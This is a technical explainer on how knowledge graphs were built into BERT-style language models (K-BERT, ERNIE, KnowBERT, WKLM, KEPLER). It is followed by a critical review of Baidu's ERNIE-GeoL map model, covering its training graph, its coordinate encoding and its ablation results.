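K-BERT puts the triples into the sentence. A program finds the names in the sentence that also occur in the graph, fetches their triples and attaches each one to its name as a branch, which turns the sentence into a tree. It doesn't add triples to the branches, so in "Tim Cook is visiting Beijing now" it adds "CEO, Apple" to "Tim Cook" but nothing about Apple. BERT takes a single sequence of tokens as input, so the program then flattens the tree into "Tim Cook CEO Apple is visiting Beijing capital China is a City now".

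That line is nonsense, so Liu and colleagues made two changes so that BERT could still read the original sentence. One was to the position numbers attached to the tokens, which BERT gets word order from. K-BERT assigns these numbers in order along the original sentence and continues the count separately along each branch, which gives "soft positions".

| Token | Tim | Cook | CEO | Apple | is | visiting | Beijing | capital | China | is a | City | now |
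|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Soft position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The word "is" gets position 3, right after "Cook", as it would in the plain sentence. But "CEO" also gets 3, so position numbers alone would make the two look interchangeable. The other change, a visibility matrix, keeps them apart. It is a grid with a row and a column for every token, with 0 where two tokens belong to the same branch and minus infinity where they don't. (The original sentence counts as a branch too, and a name belongs both to the sentence and to the triples attached to it.) K-BERT adds this grid, M, to the raw attention scores, which set how much each token draws on every other:

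$$\text{attention weights} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top} + M}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here QKᵀ holds the raw scores, d is a fixed scaling number, and softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so "Beijing" can draw on "China" but "visiting" cannot. In the next layer, "visiting" draws on "Beijing", which now contains some information from "China". A fact therefore reaches the rest of the sentence only through the name it describes.

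The grid is meant to limit what Liu and colleagues call knowledge noise, in which inserted facts distort a sentence's original meaning. They tested it on choosing the best answer to a legal question, where adding triples with the grid raised the score slightly. Without the grid, every token could draw on every other, and K-BERT did worse than plain BERT.

The clearest gain came in finding medical terms in patient records. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale up to 100, rose from 92.5 to 94.2 with a medical graph of only 13,864 triples. A general graph of 5.17 million triples raised it slightly less, to 93.8. The graphs made no consistent difference in judging whether reviews and posts were positive, since words like "terrible" convey sentiment without outside facts.

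K-BERT uses the knowledge graph during fine-tuning and afterwards, but not during pre-training. Liu and colleagues left the triples out of pre-training because they expected the constant pairing of related names to make the vectors for "Beijing" and "China" nearly identical. K-BERT therefore needs the graph and a name-matching program whenever it runs, but edits to the graph take effect at once, without retraining. If a name is missing from the graph, K-BERT adds no triples and processes the name as BERT would. Shared names are probably a bigger problem, because K-BERT looks up triples by name and not by context, so a sentence about Paris, Texas, could pick up the triples for Paris in France.

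### Entity vectors inside the network

Instead of inserting triples as words, a model can use them as numbers. TransE, a 2013 method, gives every entity and every relation a vector, and adjusts the vectors until, for true triples, the subject's vector plus the relation's vector lands close to the object's vector:

$$\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} \approx \mathbf{t}$$

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, with Beijing at (1, 3), the relation "is the capital of" at (2, −1), and China at (3.1, 2.2). Beijing plus the relation gives (3, 2). The differences between this point and China add up to a distance of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If France is at (0.1, 2.9), it is 2.9 + 0.9 = 3.8 away, so the vectors make China a far more plausible answer. The relation has the same vector for every capital, so if Paris is at (−2, 4), Paris plus the relation gives (0, 3), which is only 0.2 from France.

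Training starts from random vectors. For each true triple, the program makes a false one by swapping in a random entity, then moves the vectors so that the true triple's distance shrinks and the false one's grows. The method is simple and takes little compute, but it handles some relations badly. If thousands of shops lie in Dongcheng District, training pulls all of their vectors towards the same point, Dongcheng's vector minus the vector for "lies in". Only the shops' other triples can keep their vectors apart, and a corner shop may have few other triples.

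*ERNIE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2019) built TransE vectors into BERT. This model, from Tsinghua University and Huawei, is unrelated to Baidu's ERNIE. The two teams chose the name independently, following ELMo and BERT in naming models after Sesame Street characters.

In Tsinghua's ERNIE, a separate entity-linking program called TAGME first matches "Tim Cook" and "Beijing" to their Wikidata entries. For each entry the model has a ready-made TransE vector of 100 numbers, which stays fixed while the rest of the network trains. Zhang and colleagues made these vectors from a sample of Wikidata with 5 million entities and 24 million triples. The lower six layers of the network process the words alone. Each of the upper six runs attention among the words and, separately, among the entities, and then merges the entity's vector with the vector of the first token of its name:

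$$\mathbf{h} = \sigma(W_t\mathbf{w} + W_e\mathbf{e} + \mathbf{b})$$

In this formula **w** is the token's vector, **e** is the entity's vector, W_t, W_e and **b** are trained weights, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. The layer uses the merged vector **h** to compute a new token vector and a new entity vector for the next layer. It omits the middle term for a word that has no entity, such as "visiting", and for a name that the linker misses or the graph lacks.

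Zhang and colleagues added a task to BERT's usual pre-training. They hid 15% of the links between names and entities, replaced the entity in another 5% with a random one, and trained the model to recover the right entity. The model chose only among the entities in the same text. For the example sentence, the choice would be between Tim Cook and Beijing, which takes little knowledge of either, though the researchers dropped passages with fewer than three entities and so would have excluded this one. The task probably teaches the model to use the entity vectors more than it teaches it new facts.

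The main gain came on FewRel, a test in which the model names the relation between two entities in a sentence. F1 rose from 84.9 to 88.3, after the team had removed the test's facts from the graph. Removing either the entity vectors or the recovery task eliminated most of the gain. The paper's example suggests that the vectors help the model tell kinds of entity apart. "Bob Dylan wrote *Blowin' in the Wind*" and "Bob Dylan wrote *Chronicles: Volume One*" look alike to a model that doesn't know that the first work is a song and the second a book. A TransE vector conveys this well because songs share many relations with other songs.

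The model needs a linker and a table of vectors at run time. Zhang and colleagues put the model at 114 million parameters, barely more than BERT, but that total can't include the table, which holds 5 million vectors of 100 numbers each, more than four times as many numbers. Linking is also slow. When another team timed the model on the 68,000 training sentences of TACRED, a standard test for naming relations, linking the names took 780 seconds and a fine-tuning pass over the same sentences took 730.

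KnowBERT, described in *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2019), links names to entities inside the network. A fixed dictionary first lists the stretches of text that could be names, with up to 30 candidate entities for each. For "Beijing", the candidates might include the city, its style of opera and its airport. After the tenth of BERT's twelve layers, an added component scores each candidate by comparing its stored vector with the vector for "Beijing" in this sentence, and by how often the name refers to that candidate. It averages the vectors of the candidates that score above a threshold, weighted by their scores, and adds the result to the name's vector. Every other word in the sentence, such as "visiting", can then draw information about the city directly from this updated vector. BERT's last two layers then run as before.

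If no candidate reaches the threshold, the name gets a special NULL vector. The name of a pharmacy with no entry in the table would get the same vector. This protects the model from bad links better than a separate linker does, because the component learns when not to link a name. During training, Peters and colleagues also hid the candidates for any name that contained a hidden word, because the model could otherwise have used them to identify the word.

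Researchers tested BERT and KnowBERT on recall by writing 90,000 Wikidata facts as sentences, such as "Adidas was founded by Adolf Dassler", and hiding one of the two names. An answer scored 1 if the right token was the model's top guess, 0.5 if it was second and 0.1 if it was tenth. The average of these scores, called the mean reciprocal rank, was 0.09 for BERT. It was 0.26 for KnowBERT with entities from Wikipedia, and 0.31 when WordNet, a database of word meanings, was added. The Wikipedia version ran only 8% slower than BERT.

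That looks like the biggest improvement in recall from any of these designs, but little of it came from a graph of facts. The Wikipedia vectors were made from the text of entity descriptions, and the results didn't improve when Peters and colleagues tried vectors made from Wikidata's relations instead. The table also holds 141 million numbers for 470,000 entities, more than BERT's 110 million parameters. At the same size per entity, Baidu's 40 million POIs would need 12 billion numbers. Running time wouldn't grow much, since the component considers at most 30 candidates per name, but a plain database would hold the same addresses in far less space.

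### Hiding and swapping names

Running an entity linker takes time, and its mistakes carry over to the model. Several teams therefore used entity information only to design the training task, so the finished model had the same architecture as BERT and needed no extra components to run.

Baidu's first *ERNIE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is the simplest case, because it changes only which tokens the model has to fill in. A Chinese model usually reads one character at a time, and "Beijing" has two, 北京. If ordinary masking hides only one, the model can guess it from the other, the kind of shortcut that Allen-Zhu and Li found with "Bellevue, WA". Baidu trained its model in three stages, hiding single characters first, then whole phrases, then whole names. The method uses software that recognises names but no graph, so it treats a place that is in no database like any other.

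With a tenth of the training text, hiding phrases and names as well as characters raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.6% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Using all the text raised it to 78.4%. Sun and colleagues also gave the model six passages with a name removed. It got five right, but for the capital of Australia it answered Melbourne. BERT answered with a string of characters that is not the name of any city. The new training apparently taught the model what kind of name belongs in the gap, but not always the correct name.

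WKLM trains a model to notice when a name is wrong. In *Pretrained Encyclopedia*, Xiong, Du and colleagues (2019) took the whole of English Wikipedia, found the entities in it through Wikipedia's own links and Wikidata's lists of alternative names, and replaced some of them with other entities of the same type. "Tim Cook is visiting Beijing now" might become "Tim Cook is visiting Lagos now". The model has to judge, from its vectors for the words on either side of the name, whether someone swapped it:

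$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\log P & \text{if the name is the original} \\ -\log(1 - P) & \text{if it is a replacement} \end{cases}$$

where P is the model's probability that the name is original. Because Lagos is also a city, the new sentence is still grammatical and sensible, and only knowledge of the facts can reveal the swap. This sentence would teach the model little, since Tim Cook could visit either city. "Beijing is the capital of China" would teach it more, because a swap there makes the sentence false. The method depends on text that contains such clues, and Wikipedia has plenty.

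Xiong and colleagues made ten copies of each passage with different replacements, never replacing two neighbouring entities in the same copy. They continued ordinary masked language modelling alongside this, but with fewer words hidden. They then tested WKLM and other models on 10,000 facts from ten Wikidata relations. A model succeeded if it ranked the right answer in its top ten from a list of 190 to 906 candidates. WKLM did so for 28.9% of the facts on average, compared with 16.3% for GPT-2, the best of the other models. On capitals, WKLM reached 49.1%, while BERT was below 2%.

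On facts about places, WKLM did better than both versions of BERT at naming the area in which something lies, but worse than the larger BERT at places of birth and worse than both at places of death. Xiong and colleagues suspect that BERT does well on places of birth and death because Wikipedia often puts a place at the end of a sentence, as the test questions did. They tested facts linking the most common entities, so the results can't show whether the training helps with rare ones. A million more steps of BERT's ordinary training gave almost the same gain on trivia questions as WKLM's new task, but no gain in sorting entities into fine-grained types.

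WKLM needs neither an entity linker nor a knowledge graph at run time. Training leaves names without a Wikidata entry out of the swaps, so the model learns about them only as BERT would.

Shen, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Structured Knowledge in Text via Graph-Guided Representation Learning*, used a graph to choose which words to hide. Their graph was ConceptNet, which links everyday concepts such as "alarm" and "get up early". A program finds the graph's entities in a passage and decides how often to hide each one:

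$$P(\text{hide } e) \propto \mathbb{1}[\text{DF}(e) < R] \times \text{number of nearby entities}$$

The first factor is 1 unless the entity's document count, DF, is too high for the cut-off R, in which case it is 0. This rules out phrases like "what do". The second factor is the number of other entities in the same passage that lie within a few steps of *e* in the graph, kept between a fixed minimum and maximum. In the small graph around the example sentence, no path joins Tim Cook to Beijing, so each would get the minimum weight. In "Beijing is the capital of China", a single edge joins Beijing and China, so the program would hide one of them more often. Training then concentrates on gaps that the model can fill by knowing a relation.

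The graph also supplies wrong answers for training. For each hidden entity, the program draws another from the graph, favouring entities that share a relation with the right one. For "Beijing" this could be another city. The model scores how well each entity fits the gap. An extra loss, which Shen and colleagues add to the usual one for hidden words, penalises the model unless the right entity scores higher by a set margin. The model never reads a triple, and in use it needs no linker and no graph. An entity outside the graph can still be hidden, because a fifth of the time the program hides a random stretch of text.

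Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 72.1% for RoBERTa to 74.1%. In a separate run with BERT on the development questions, it rose from 65.5% to 69.0%. Of that 3.5-point gain, 2.2 points came from training with ordinary masking on the extra text, 14 million sentences about science and everyday life. Using the graph to choose what to mask, instead of picking entities at random, added only 0.4 points.

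### One model for text and graph

KEPLER trains the same network on words and on triples. In *KEPLER* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2019), entities have no stored vectors. To get a vector for Beijing, the model reads the opening section of Wikipedia's article on Beijing, up to 512 tokens, and its output at a marker placed at the start of the text becomes the vector. It does the same for China. Each of the 822 relations has a trained vector of its own. The TransE rule then applies as before, and gives a distance d for the true triple and another for a false one with a random entity in it. The graph loss is

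$$L_{\text{graph}} = -\log \sigma(\gamma - d_{\text{true}}) - \log \sigma(d_{\text{false}} - \gamma),$$

where σ is the logistic function and γ, a fixed margin, is 4. With the distances from the earlier example, 0.3 for China and 3.8 for France, the true triple adds only 0.02 to the loss and the false one adds 0.80. The next training step will therefore mostly push France away. The full loss is the sum of the graph loss and the ordinary loss for hidden words:

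$$L = L_{\text{graph}} + L_{\text{words}}$$

The graph loss is computed on descriptions of entities, and the word loss on Wikipedia and books. Both update the same weights, so what the model learns from the triple about Beijing and China can affect how it processes "Tim Cook is visiting Beijing now". The model processes that sentence as RoBERTa would, without a linker or a graph. The word loss is essential. When Wang and colleagues trained on the graph loss alone, F1 on TACRED was 62.0, compared with 70.2 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same text with no graph. With both losses it was 72.0. They also rebuilt Tsinghua's ERNIE and KnowBERT on RoBERTa instead of BERT, and neither beat the plain model by more than 0.2 points.

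Training on a graph of 4.6 million entities and 20.6 million triples hardly changed KEPLER's ability to state facts. On one large set of fill-in questions, such as "Paris is the capital of" followed by a gap, it answered 24.6% correctly, compared with 23.2% for the RoBERTa model without a graph. The older BERT got 31.1%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its different vocabulary. The graph loss rewards the model for placing Beijing's description close to China's, but never for writing "China" after "Beijing is the capital of". The small gain is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model can store facts it can't produce.

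KEPLER helped slightly more with rare entities than with common ones. Wang and colleagues divided the names in TACRED into five groups by how often Wikipedia links to them, and KEPLER's advantage was 0.6 points in the rarest group and 0.1 to 0.4 in the others. They don't claim that the overall gain came mostly from rare names, and these differences are too small to show that it did.

KEPLER computes an entity's vector from text, so it can handle an entity that was never in the graph if someone has described it. Wang and colleagues tested this on 7,475 entities left out of the training graph. Given a relation and the entity at one end, KEPLER ranked the correct entity at the other end in its top ten 71.9% of the time, compared with 19.6% for RoBERTa. It ranked the correct entity first only 15.4% of the time, which they consider too low for practical use. Every entity in this graph has a Wikipedia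 article, whereas a new pharmacy has a name, an address and perhaps opening hours, which is a poorer description than any the model trained on.

### From BERT to large generative models

Once training is over, the four designs make very different demands.

| Design | What it needs at run time | A name that the graph lacks | Main gain in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples in the input (K-BERT) | Name matching and the graph | Read as in BERT | Medical terms, F1 92.5 to 94.2 |
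| Entity vectors in the network (Tsinghua's ERNIE, KnowBERT) | A linker and a table of vectors | No entity vector (ERNIE) or a NULL vector (KnowBERT) | ERNIE: relations, F1 84.9 to 88.3. KnowBERT: recall of facts, 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Graph-guided training tasks (WKLM, graph-guided masking) | Nothing extra | Little or no special training | WKLM: completing facts, 16.3% to 28.9%. Graph-guided masking: everyday knowledge, 72.1% to 74.1% |
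| Joint text and graph losses (KEPLER) | Nothing extra | Vector from a description, if there is one | Relations, F1 70.2 to 72.0 |

Putting triples in the input has lasted best, though not in K-BERT's form. Many current systems fetch facts from a graph when a question comes in and add them to the prompt as ordinary text, with no soft positions or visibility matrix. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review how graphs help large language models. Most of the designs they list for changing a model's training, including ERNIE and KnowBERT, are additions to BERT-sized models. The work they describe on large generative models mostly leaves pre-training unchanged, and fetches facts from a graph or checks the model's answer against one.

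*Combining pre-trained language models and structured knowledge* (Colon-Hernandez, Havasi and colleagues, 2021) describes KALM, a 2020 system that added entity vectors to the word vectors at the input of the generative model GPT-2. An extra loss trained the model to produce output closer to the right entity's vector than to a wrong one's. Few systems have followed it, as far as the reviews show, probably for practical reasons. The entity linker has to run again as the model writes new text, and the vectors have to change whenever the graph does. A company that already keeps an up-to-date database can more easily put the relevant record in the prompt.

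Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models*, note that prompting had begun to replace fine-tuning. ERNIE, KnowBERT and KEPLER made their gains in classifying relations after fine-tuning on thousands of labelled sentences, whereas a chat model usually gets a question and no labelled examples. The same survey describes DKPLM, which concentrates on adding graph knowledge for entities that rarely appear in text, though it is also a BERT-era model.

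Graph-guided masking has no direct counterpart in next-word prediction, because there are no masked words to choose. Next-word prediction still has part of the same effect, since a generative model has to predict the first token of "Tim Cook" without seeing the rest of the name, although it can then use "Tim" to predict "Cook". People who now train large models on a graph mostly write its triples out as sentences, which requires no change to the model or the loss. Joint training is still used in specialised models such as ERNIE-GeoL, which has separate losses for words and locations.

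## How did Baidu Maps teach a model place names and coordinates, and what did it gain?

ERNIE-GeoL has the size and basic design of BERT, with twelve layers and 110 million parameters. Huang and colleagues mainly changed the training, which took about a week on 16 Nvidia A100 processors. Baidu Maps has used the model since April 2021.

### 40 million places and 120 million searches

The graph's nodes are 40 million POIs from Baidu's database and 120 million queries that users typed into the search box over three months. Three kinds of edge join them.

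| Edge | What it joins | Number | Share of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search click | A query and the POI that the user picked from the results | 175 million | 8% |
| Journey | A POI and the one the same user went to next | 1,574 million | 75% |
| Shared cell | Two POIs in the same small cell of a grid over the Earth | 363 million | 17% |

Search clicks link the different ways people write a place's name. The user who typed "Yichi Food" still clicked on Yizi Food, so the graph connects the misspelling to the correct name. To save training time, Huang and colleagues kept only the four most frequent queries for each POI. This would allow at most 160 million edges, and they don't explain the other 15 million. Journeys capture habits, such as going from a workplace to a market. Shared cells give each place a context, as a sentence does for a word.

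Every node is a piece of text. A query is what the user typed, and a POI is its name followed by its address and type, such as "Yizi Food (Suzhou) Co.", an address in Suzhou Industrial Park, and "Company". Huang and colleagues used text instead of ID numbers so that the model could handle POIs that open after training.

### Turning the graph into documents

A program turns the graph into training documents by random walk. It starts at a node, moves to a random neighbour, then to a neighbour of that one, and writes down the text of each node it visits. The probability of moving from node *v* to a neighbour *u* is

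$$p(u \mid v) = \frac{\lambda_t}{N_t(v)},$$

where *t* is the type of edge between them, N_t(v) is the number of neighbours that *v* has through edges of that type, and λ_t is the weight of the type: 0.5 for search clicks, 0.25 for journeys and 0.25 for shared cells. Suppose Yizi Food has four queries, 50 journey neighbours and 20 neighbours in its cell. The walk then moves to any one query with a probability of 0.125, to any one journey neighbour with 0.005, and to any one cell neighbour with 0.0125.

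Half of the steps from a POI therefore lead to a query, although search clicks are only 8% of the edges. Queries have only search-click edges, so the next step leads back to a POI. A walk could go from the query "No.1 Songzhuang Road Yichi Food" to Yizi Food, then to another company in the same cell, and then to the market where that company's employees shop.

Huang and colleagues sampled 800 million documents averaging ten nodes each, or 400 billion words. That is about 120 times as many words as in BERT's training text, but the walks draw them from only 160 million short texts. With these weights, each point of interest should appear about 130 times on average. With so few repetitions, 110 million parameters probably can't store even rough positions for 40 million places, so ERNIE-GeoL most likely learned mainly how district, street and building names relate to locations, and far less about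 individual shops.

### Mixing a place with its neighbours

No grammar connects one node of a walk to the next, so Huang and colleagues had the model's twelve layers process each node separately rather than read a document as one long text. For each node, the layers produce a vector for every token and a summary vector for the whole node, taken at a marker placed at the start.

An added layer called TranSAGE then mixes the summaries of all the nodes in the document through attention. Unlike an ordinary attention layer, which applies the same trained weights to every input, it has separate weights for POIs and queries, so the model can learn to treat a query differently from a nearby shop. One more Transformer layer processes each node's tokens again together with its mixed summary. The model then predicts hidden words from the token vectors and the location from the summary.

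The mixing layer lets the model use one node to fill a gap in another. If training hides "Yizi Food" in the company's record, the model can use the summary of the query "Yichi Food" to help predict it, and so learns to connect the two spellings. Only one vector per node passes through the layer, so the model can't copy the answer letter by letter.

Four of the five tasks on which Huang and colleagues tested the model don't use this mixing layer after pre-training. Their input is plain text, such as a search query, which the model encodes with only its first twelve layers. Like KEPLER, the model then needs no graph at run time, so the graph can help only through its effect on the weights during pre-training. The fifth task is recommending the next place to visit, where the mixing layer combines a sequence of earlier visits.

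### Hiding whole place names

The word task is masked language modelling, with place names and other parts of addresses as the units. Software from Baidu's search engine divides each document into these units, and each unit has a 15% chance of being selected. Within a selected unit, the training program replaces a word with a blank 70% of the time, a misspelling 10% of the time and a random word 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%.

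Selecting whole names reduces the "Bellevue, WA" shortcut but doesn't remove it. The program treats each word of a name separately, so at least one word of a four-word name stays unchanged about a third of the time.

The misspellings come from users' searches. When a query led to a click on a POI, the program treats every query word that isn't in the POI's name as a misspelling. "Yichi" counts as one, but so would a correctly written street name, since streets are part of the address and not the name. The list must therefore be noisy. It still has an advantage over random typing errors, because people's real mistakes follow patterns, and Huang and colleagues expect the model to apply those patterns to names it has not seen.

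### Turning coordinates into 33 characters

For the location task, Huang and colleagues took the prediction target from S2, a software library that divides the Earth's surface into a hierarchy of cells. According to S2 Geometry's *s2cell hierarchy*, the library projects the six faces of a cube onto a sphere to make six cells at level 0. It then repeatedly divides each cell into four, down to cells about a centimetre wide at level 30.

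ERNIE-GeoL uses level 15 for the shared-cell edges and level 22 as the finest level it predicts. Huang and colleagues give the areas of these cells as about 200 and 2 square metres, which can't be right. A level 0 cell covers about 85 million square kilometres, according to Microsoft's *geo_point_to_s2cell function*, and each level divides the area by four:

$$\frac{85{,}011{,}012 \text{ km}^2}{4^{15}} \approx 0.08 \text{ km}^2, \qquad \frac{85{,}011{,}012 \text{ km}^2}{4^{22}} \approx 4.8 \text{ m}^2.$$

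The published figures look like the side lengths of cells. Microsoft lists sides of 212 to 306 metres at level 15 and of 1.7 to 2 metres at level 22. Two POIs linked by a shared-cell edge are therefore within the same few city blocks, not the same shop-sized plot. This fits the graph's 363 million edges, which give each POI about 18 neighbours on average, because few plots 14 metres square contain that many POIs.

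Level 22 has 105 trillion cells, far too many for a network to have one output for each, so Huang and colleagues had the network predict the cell's written code one character at a time.

S2 identifies a cell by a string of bits. Three bits give the face of the cube, two bits per level pick one of four smaller cells, and a final 1 marks the end. The library writes this string in hexadecimal, where each character (0 to 9 or a to f) represents four bits, and drops the trailing zeros. The code therefore grows by one character every two levels. For example, the level 9 cell "35f054" contains the level 10 cell "35f057", whose code differs only in the last character.

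For each such pair of levels, Huang and colleagues record three characters: the last character of the odd level's code, the last character of the even level's code, and the second-to-last character, which is the same in both. For "35f05**4**" and "35f05**7**" these are 4, 7 and 5, or "475". The other groups in their example come from the larger cells that contain this one.

| Levels | Code at the odd level | Code at the even level | Width of the even-level cell | Target |
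|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 34 | 35 | 1,825–2,489 km | 453 |
| 3 and 4 | 35c | 35f | 432–636 km | cf5 |
| 5 and 6 | 35f4 | 35f1 | 108–156 km | 41f |
| 7 and 8 | 35f04 | 35f05 | 27–39 km | 450 |
| 9 and 10 | 35f054 | 35f057 | 7–10 km | 475 |

For a POI in this cell, which lies in the north-west of Beijing, the model should output "453 cf5 41f 450 475" and then six more groups for levels 11 to 22. That makes eleven groups of three, or 33 characters. A separate small classifier predicts each of them from the POI's summary vector **h**:

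$$p(\text{character } j) = \text{softmax}(\mathbf{h}W_j),$$

where W_j is a table of trained weights with 16 columns, one for each possible character. The whole output layer needs 528 outputs instead of 105 trillion.

The code is longer than it has to be. Huang and colleagues say that all this information is necessary to recover every level, but the level 22 code has only twelve characters and already determines every larger cell around it. In each group of three characters, the second also determines the first, because 1, 3, 5 or 7 always follows a 4, and 9, b, d or f always follows a c. Huang and colleagues did not try a shorter code, so it isn't known whether the repetition helps.

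The 33 classifiers work independently, so they can also produce a group like "4f5", which matches no cell. Huang and colleagues accept that this design ignores the links between characters because it lets the model compute all 33 at once.

They also don't mention giving the early characters more weight. Without that weighting, the penalty for one wrong character is the same whether it moves a place by a thousand kilometres or by two metres, just as with digits in a sentence. Nearby places can also have quite different codes if a cell boundary separates them. The task's main advantage over digits in text is probably that it trains the model on the location of every POI in every document, without a tokenizer that splits the coordinates unhelpfully.

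### Five tasks

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned ERNIE-GeoL and the three generic models on the same examples for five map tasks. ERNIE 2.0 was the best generic model on all five.

| Task | What the score measures | Test examples | ERNIE 2.0 | ERNIE-GeoL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query intent | Queries sorted correctly into four kinds | 5,000 | 89.2% | 91.6% |
| Query–POI matching | Pairs of query and POI given the right one of four grades of relevance | 4,000 | 82.9% | 83.3% |
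| Address parsing | F1 for dividing addresses into 22 kinds of part | 10,000 | 85.1 | 87.9 |
| Geocoding | Addresses placed within 3 km of their true position | 1,000 | 46.4% | 65.5% |
| Next POI | Cases where the place a user visited next was among the top 50 suggestions | 300,000 | 12.0% | 15.6% |

The average rose from 63.1 to 68.8, and geocoding accounted for two thirds of that rise. ERNIE-GeoL made about a fifth fewer errors on query intent and address parsing.

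The matching gain of 0.4 points amounts to 17 more correct pairs out of 4,000, which could easily be chance. The task had room for improvement. Annotators graded ten POIs for each query, but four were random, and most of those were presumably easy to reject. If the models got all four right, they graded only about 72% of the other six correctly. A more likely reason for the small gain is that a model can do much of this task by comparing two texts in its input, whereas geocoding an address requires information that the input doesn't contain.

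The geocoding result is large enough to be real, but the measure is coarse. A model needs only the first 18 of the 33 characters to identify the correct level-12 cell, which is about two kilometres wide, and so come within three kilometres of the address. The score therefore doesn't show whether the model learned the remaining characters. Over a third of the addresses were still more than three kilometres off.

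Baidu's existing geocoding service labelled the 2.2 million training addresses. Huang and colleagues say only that its accuracy is below 100%. People annotated the test addresses, but the paper doesn't report the existing service's score on them, so readers can't tell whether ERNIE-GeoL did better than the service. Baidu may use the model's output as one signal among several, in which case a model that scores 65.5% on its own could still be useful.

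The test addresses came from users and were often badly written. In one set of examples, the model found the same block in Changchun from an address without its city and province, from one with the street and district run together, and from one that included the words "one large closet". Huang and colleagues argue that such wording keeps the test separate from the tidy records used in pre-training. The wording differs, but many of the places and their coordinates were probably in the graph. This is a fair test of whether the model can use messy descriptions to recall places it was trained on, an ability a map service needs. It gives little idea of how the model would handle a street built after the training data were collected.

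For next-POI recommendation, the model chose among 6 million POIs in Beijing. The test visits came from a six-month period, and the graph's journey edges came from three months of logs. Huang and colleagues do not rule out an overlap between the two periods. If the periods did overlap, some of the visits to be predicted were already edges in the graph.

The published results also have no margins of error. A single run on 1,000 test addresses can only give scores in steps of 0.001, but the geocoding scores have four decimal places, so they are probably averages over several runs. Averaging would reduce the effect of random variation in training, but the small test sets would still limit how much can be concluded from small differences in score.

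As further evidence that the model connects text with geography, Huang and colleagues plotted the vectors of the 500 most-searched POIs in 31 provinces. Places in the same province clustered together, and the clusters for the three north-eastern provinces lay next to each other. BERT's plot was more jumbled. The clustering is weaker evidence than the arrangement of neighbouring provinces, because the input included each POI's address, which usually contains the province's name. Huang and colleagues also found that subtracting the vector for Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong Province, from Guangdong's vector and adding Kunming's gave a result closest to Yunnan Province, whose capital is Kunming. They gave only two such examples, both of which they chose themselves.

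### Taking the model apart

Huang and colleagues then trained five versions of the model, each with one part missing.

| Version | Intent | Matching | Parsing | Geocoding | Next POI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ERNIE-GeoL | 91.6 | 83.3 | 87.9 | 65.5 | 15.6 |
| No coordinate task | 90.7 | 80.5 | 86.8 | 54.4 | 13.0 |
| No graph | 91.0 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 58.1 | 13.6 |
| No journey edges | 90.8 | 81.3 | 87.2 | 62.7 | 14.0 |
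| No search-click edges | 91.6 | 80.7 | 87.8 | 63.8 | 14.1 |
| No shared-cell edges | 91.5 | 83.1 | 87.8 | 61.6 | 14.6 |
| ERNIE 2.0, for comparison | 89.2 | 82.9 | 85.1 | 46.4 | 12.0 |

Without the coordinate task, the geocoding score fell by 11 points, the largest drop on any task, but this version still beat ERNIE 2.0 by 8 points. It had not been trained to predict locations before fine-tuning. However, it had been trained on 400 billion words of names and addresses, and the shared-cell edges, which Baidu derived from coordinates, still put nearby places in the same documents.

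The version without the graph was trained on the same texts and the same coordinate task, but it processed each text separately. It scored 58.1% on geocoding, nearly 12 points above ERNIE 2.0 and 7 points below the complete model. A map company without search logs could therefore get much of the geocoding gain from a plain list of places and their coordinates.

Every version of the model was trained with the graph, the coordinates or both, so the experiments can't show how much of the gain came simply from reading Baidu's text. The right control would be a model of the same size trained only to fill in hidden names in the same records and queries. If the graph and the coordinates contributed independently, adding 11.1 and 7.4 points, this control would score about 47%, almost the same as ERNIE 2.0. But they may well reinforce each other. For example, knowing that two shops are neighbours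 is more useful to a model that also has to predict where they are. The control would then score higher than 47%, and some of the gain attributed to the graph and the coordinates in the table would be due to the text. A control score close to 54% would mean that the graph does almost nothing for geocoding unless the model also trains on coordinates.

The least expected result is in matching, where four of the five reduced versions scored at least 1.5 points below all three generic models. Huang and colleagues don't comment on this, or say whether they started from a generic model's weights or from random ones. If they started from random weights, ERNIE-GeoL had trained on almost no ordinary Chinese, and it may have needed every part of its training to make up for that. If they started from a generic model, the specialised training may have overwritten some of what the model had learned about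 language. Either way, specialised pre-training can make a model worse at a task it was meant to improve, and the complete ERNIE-GeoL only narrowly avoided this.

Each type of edge helped roughly the tasks its name suggests. Removing shared cells hurt geocoding most, by 3.8 points, and removing search clicks hurt matching most, by 2.6 points. Journeys were expected to matter for recommending the next place, and removing them lowered that score by 1.5 points, but removing search clicks lowered it nearly as much. Huang and colleagues call journeys the most important of the three because the average fell furthest without them, but the averages for the three versions are within about half a point of each other, too close for a firm ranking.

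All the data in these experiments, including the graph, the search logs and the test sets, are Baidu's own. Baidu also claims that the model "significantly benefits" its services, but the paper gives no figures from live use.

### What Baidu has published since

ERNIE-GeoL's graph is a snapshot of map data that changes quickly. *DuMapper* (2024), which describes Baidu's system for checking POIs against street photographs, reports that 74.5% of the POIs at Baidu Maps had some attribute updated in 2020. Many of those updates may have concerned opening hours or telephone numbers, which ERNIE-GeoL never learned. But the graph also lacks shops that opened after it was built and includes ones that have since closed, and correcting this requires rebuilding the graph and retraining the model.

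Huang and colleagues planned to add satellite images and street views. Huang also worked on a later Baidu Research model, *ReFound* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which describes a patch of a city from a satellite image and the names, types and positions of its POIs. The team tested it in two cities on tasks such as estimating population. A city has at most tens of thousands of these patches, too few to train a large model from scratch, so the team also trained it to imitate general language and image models. It describes areas and doesn't look up addresses, so it doesn't replace ERNIE-GeoL.

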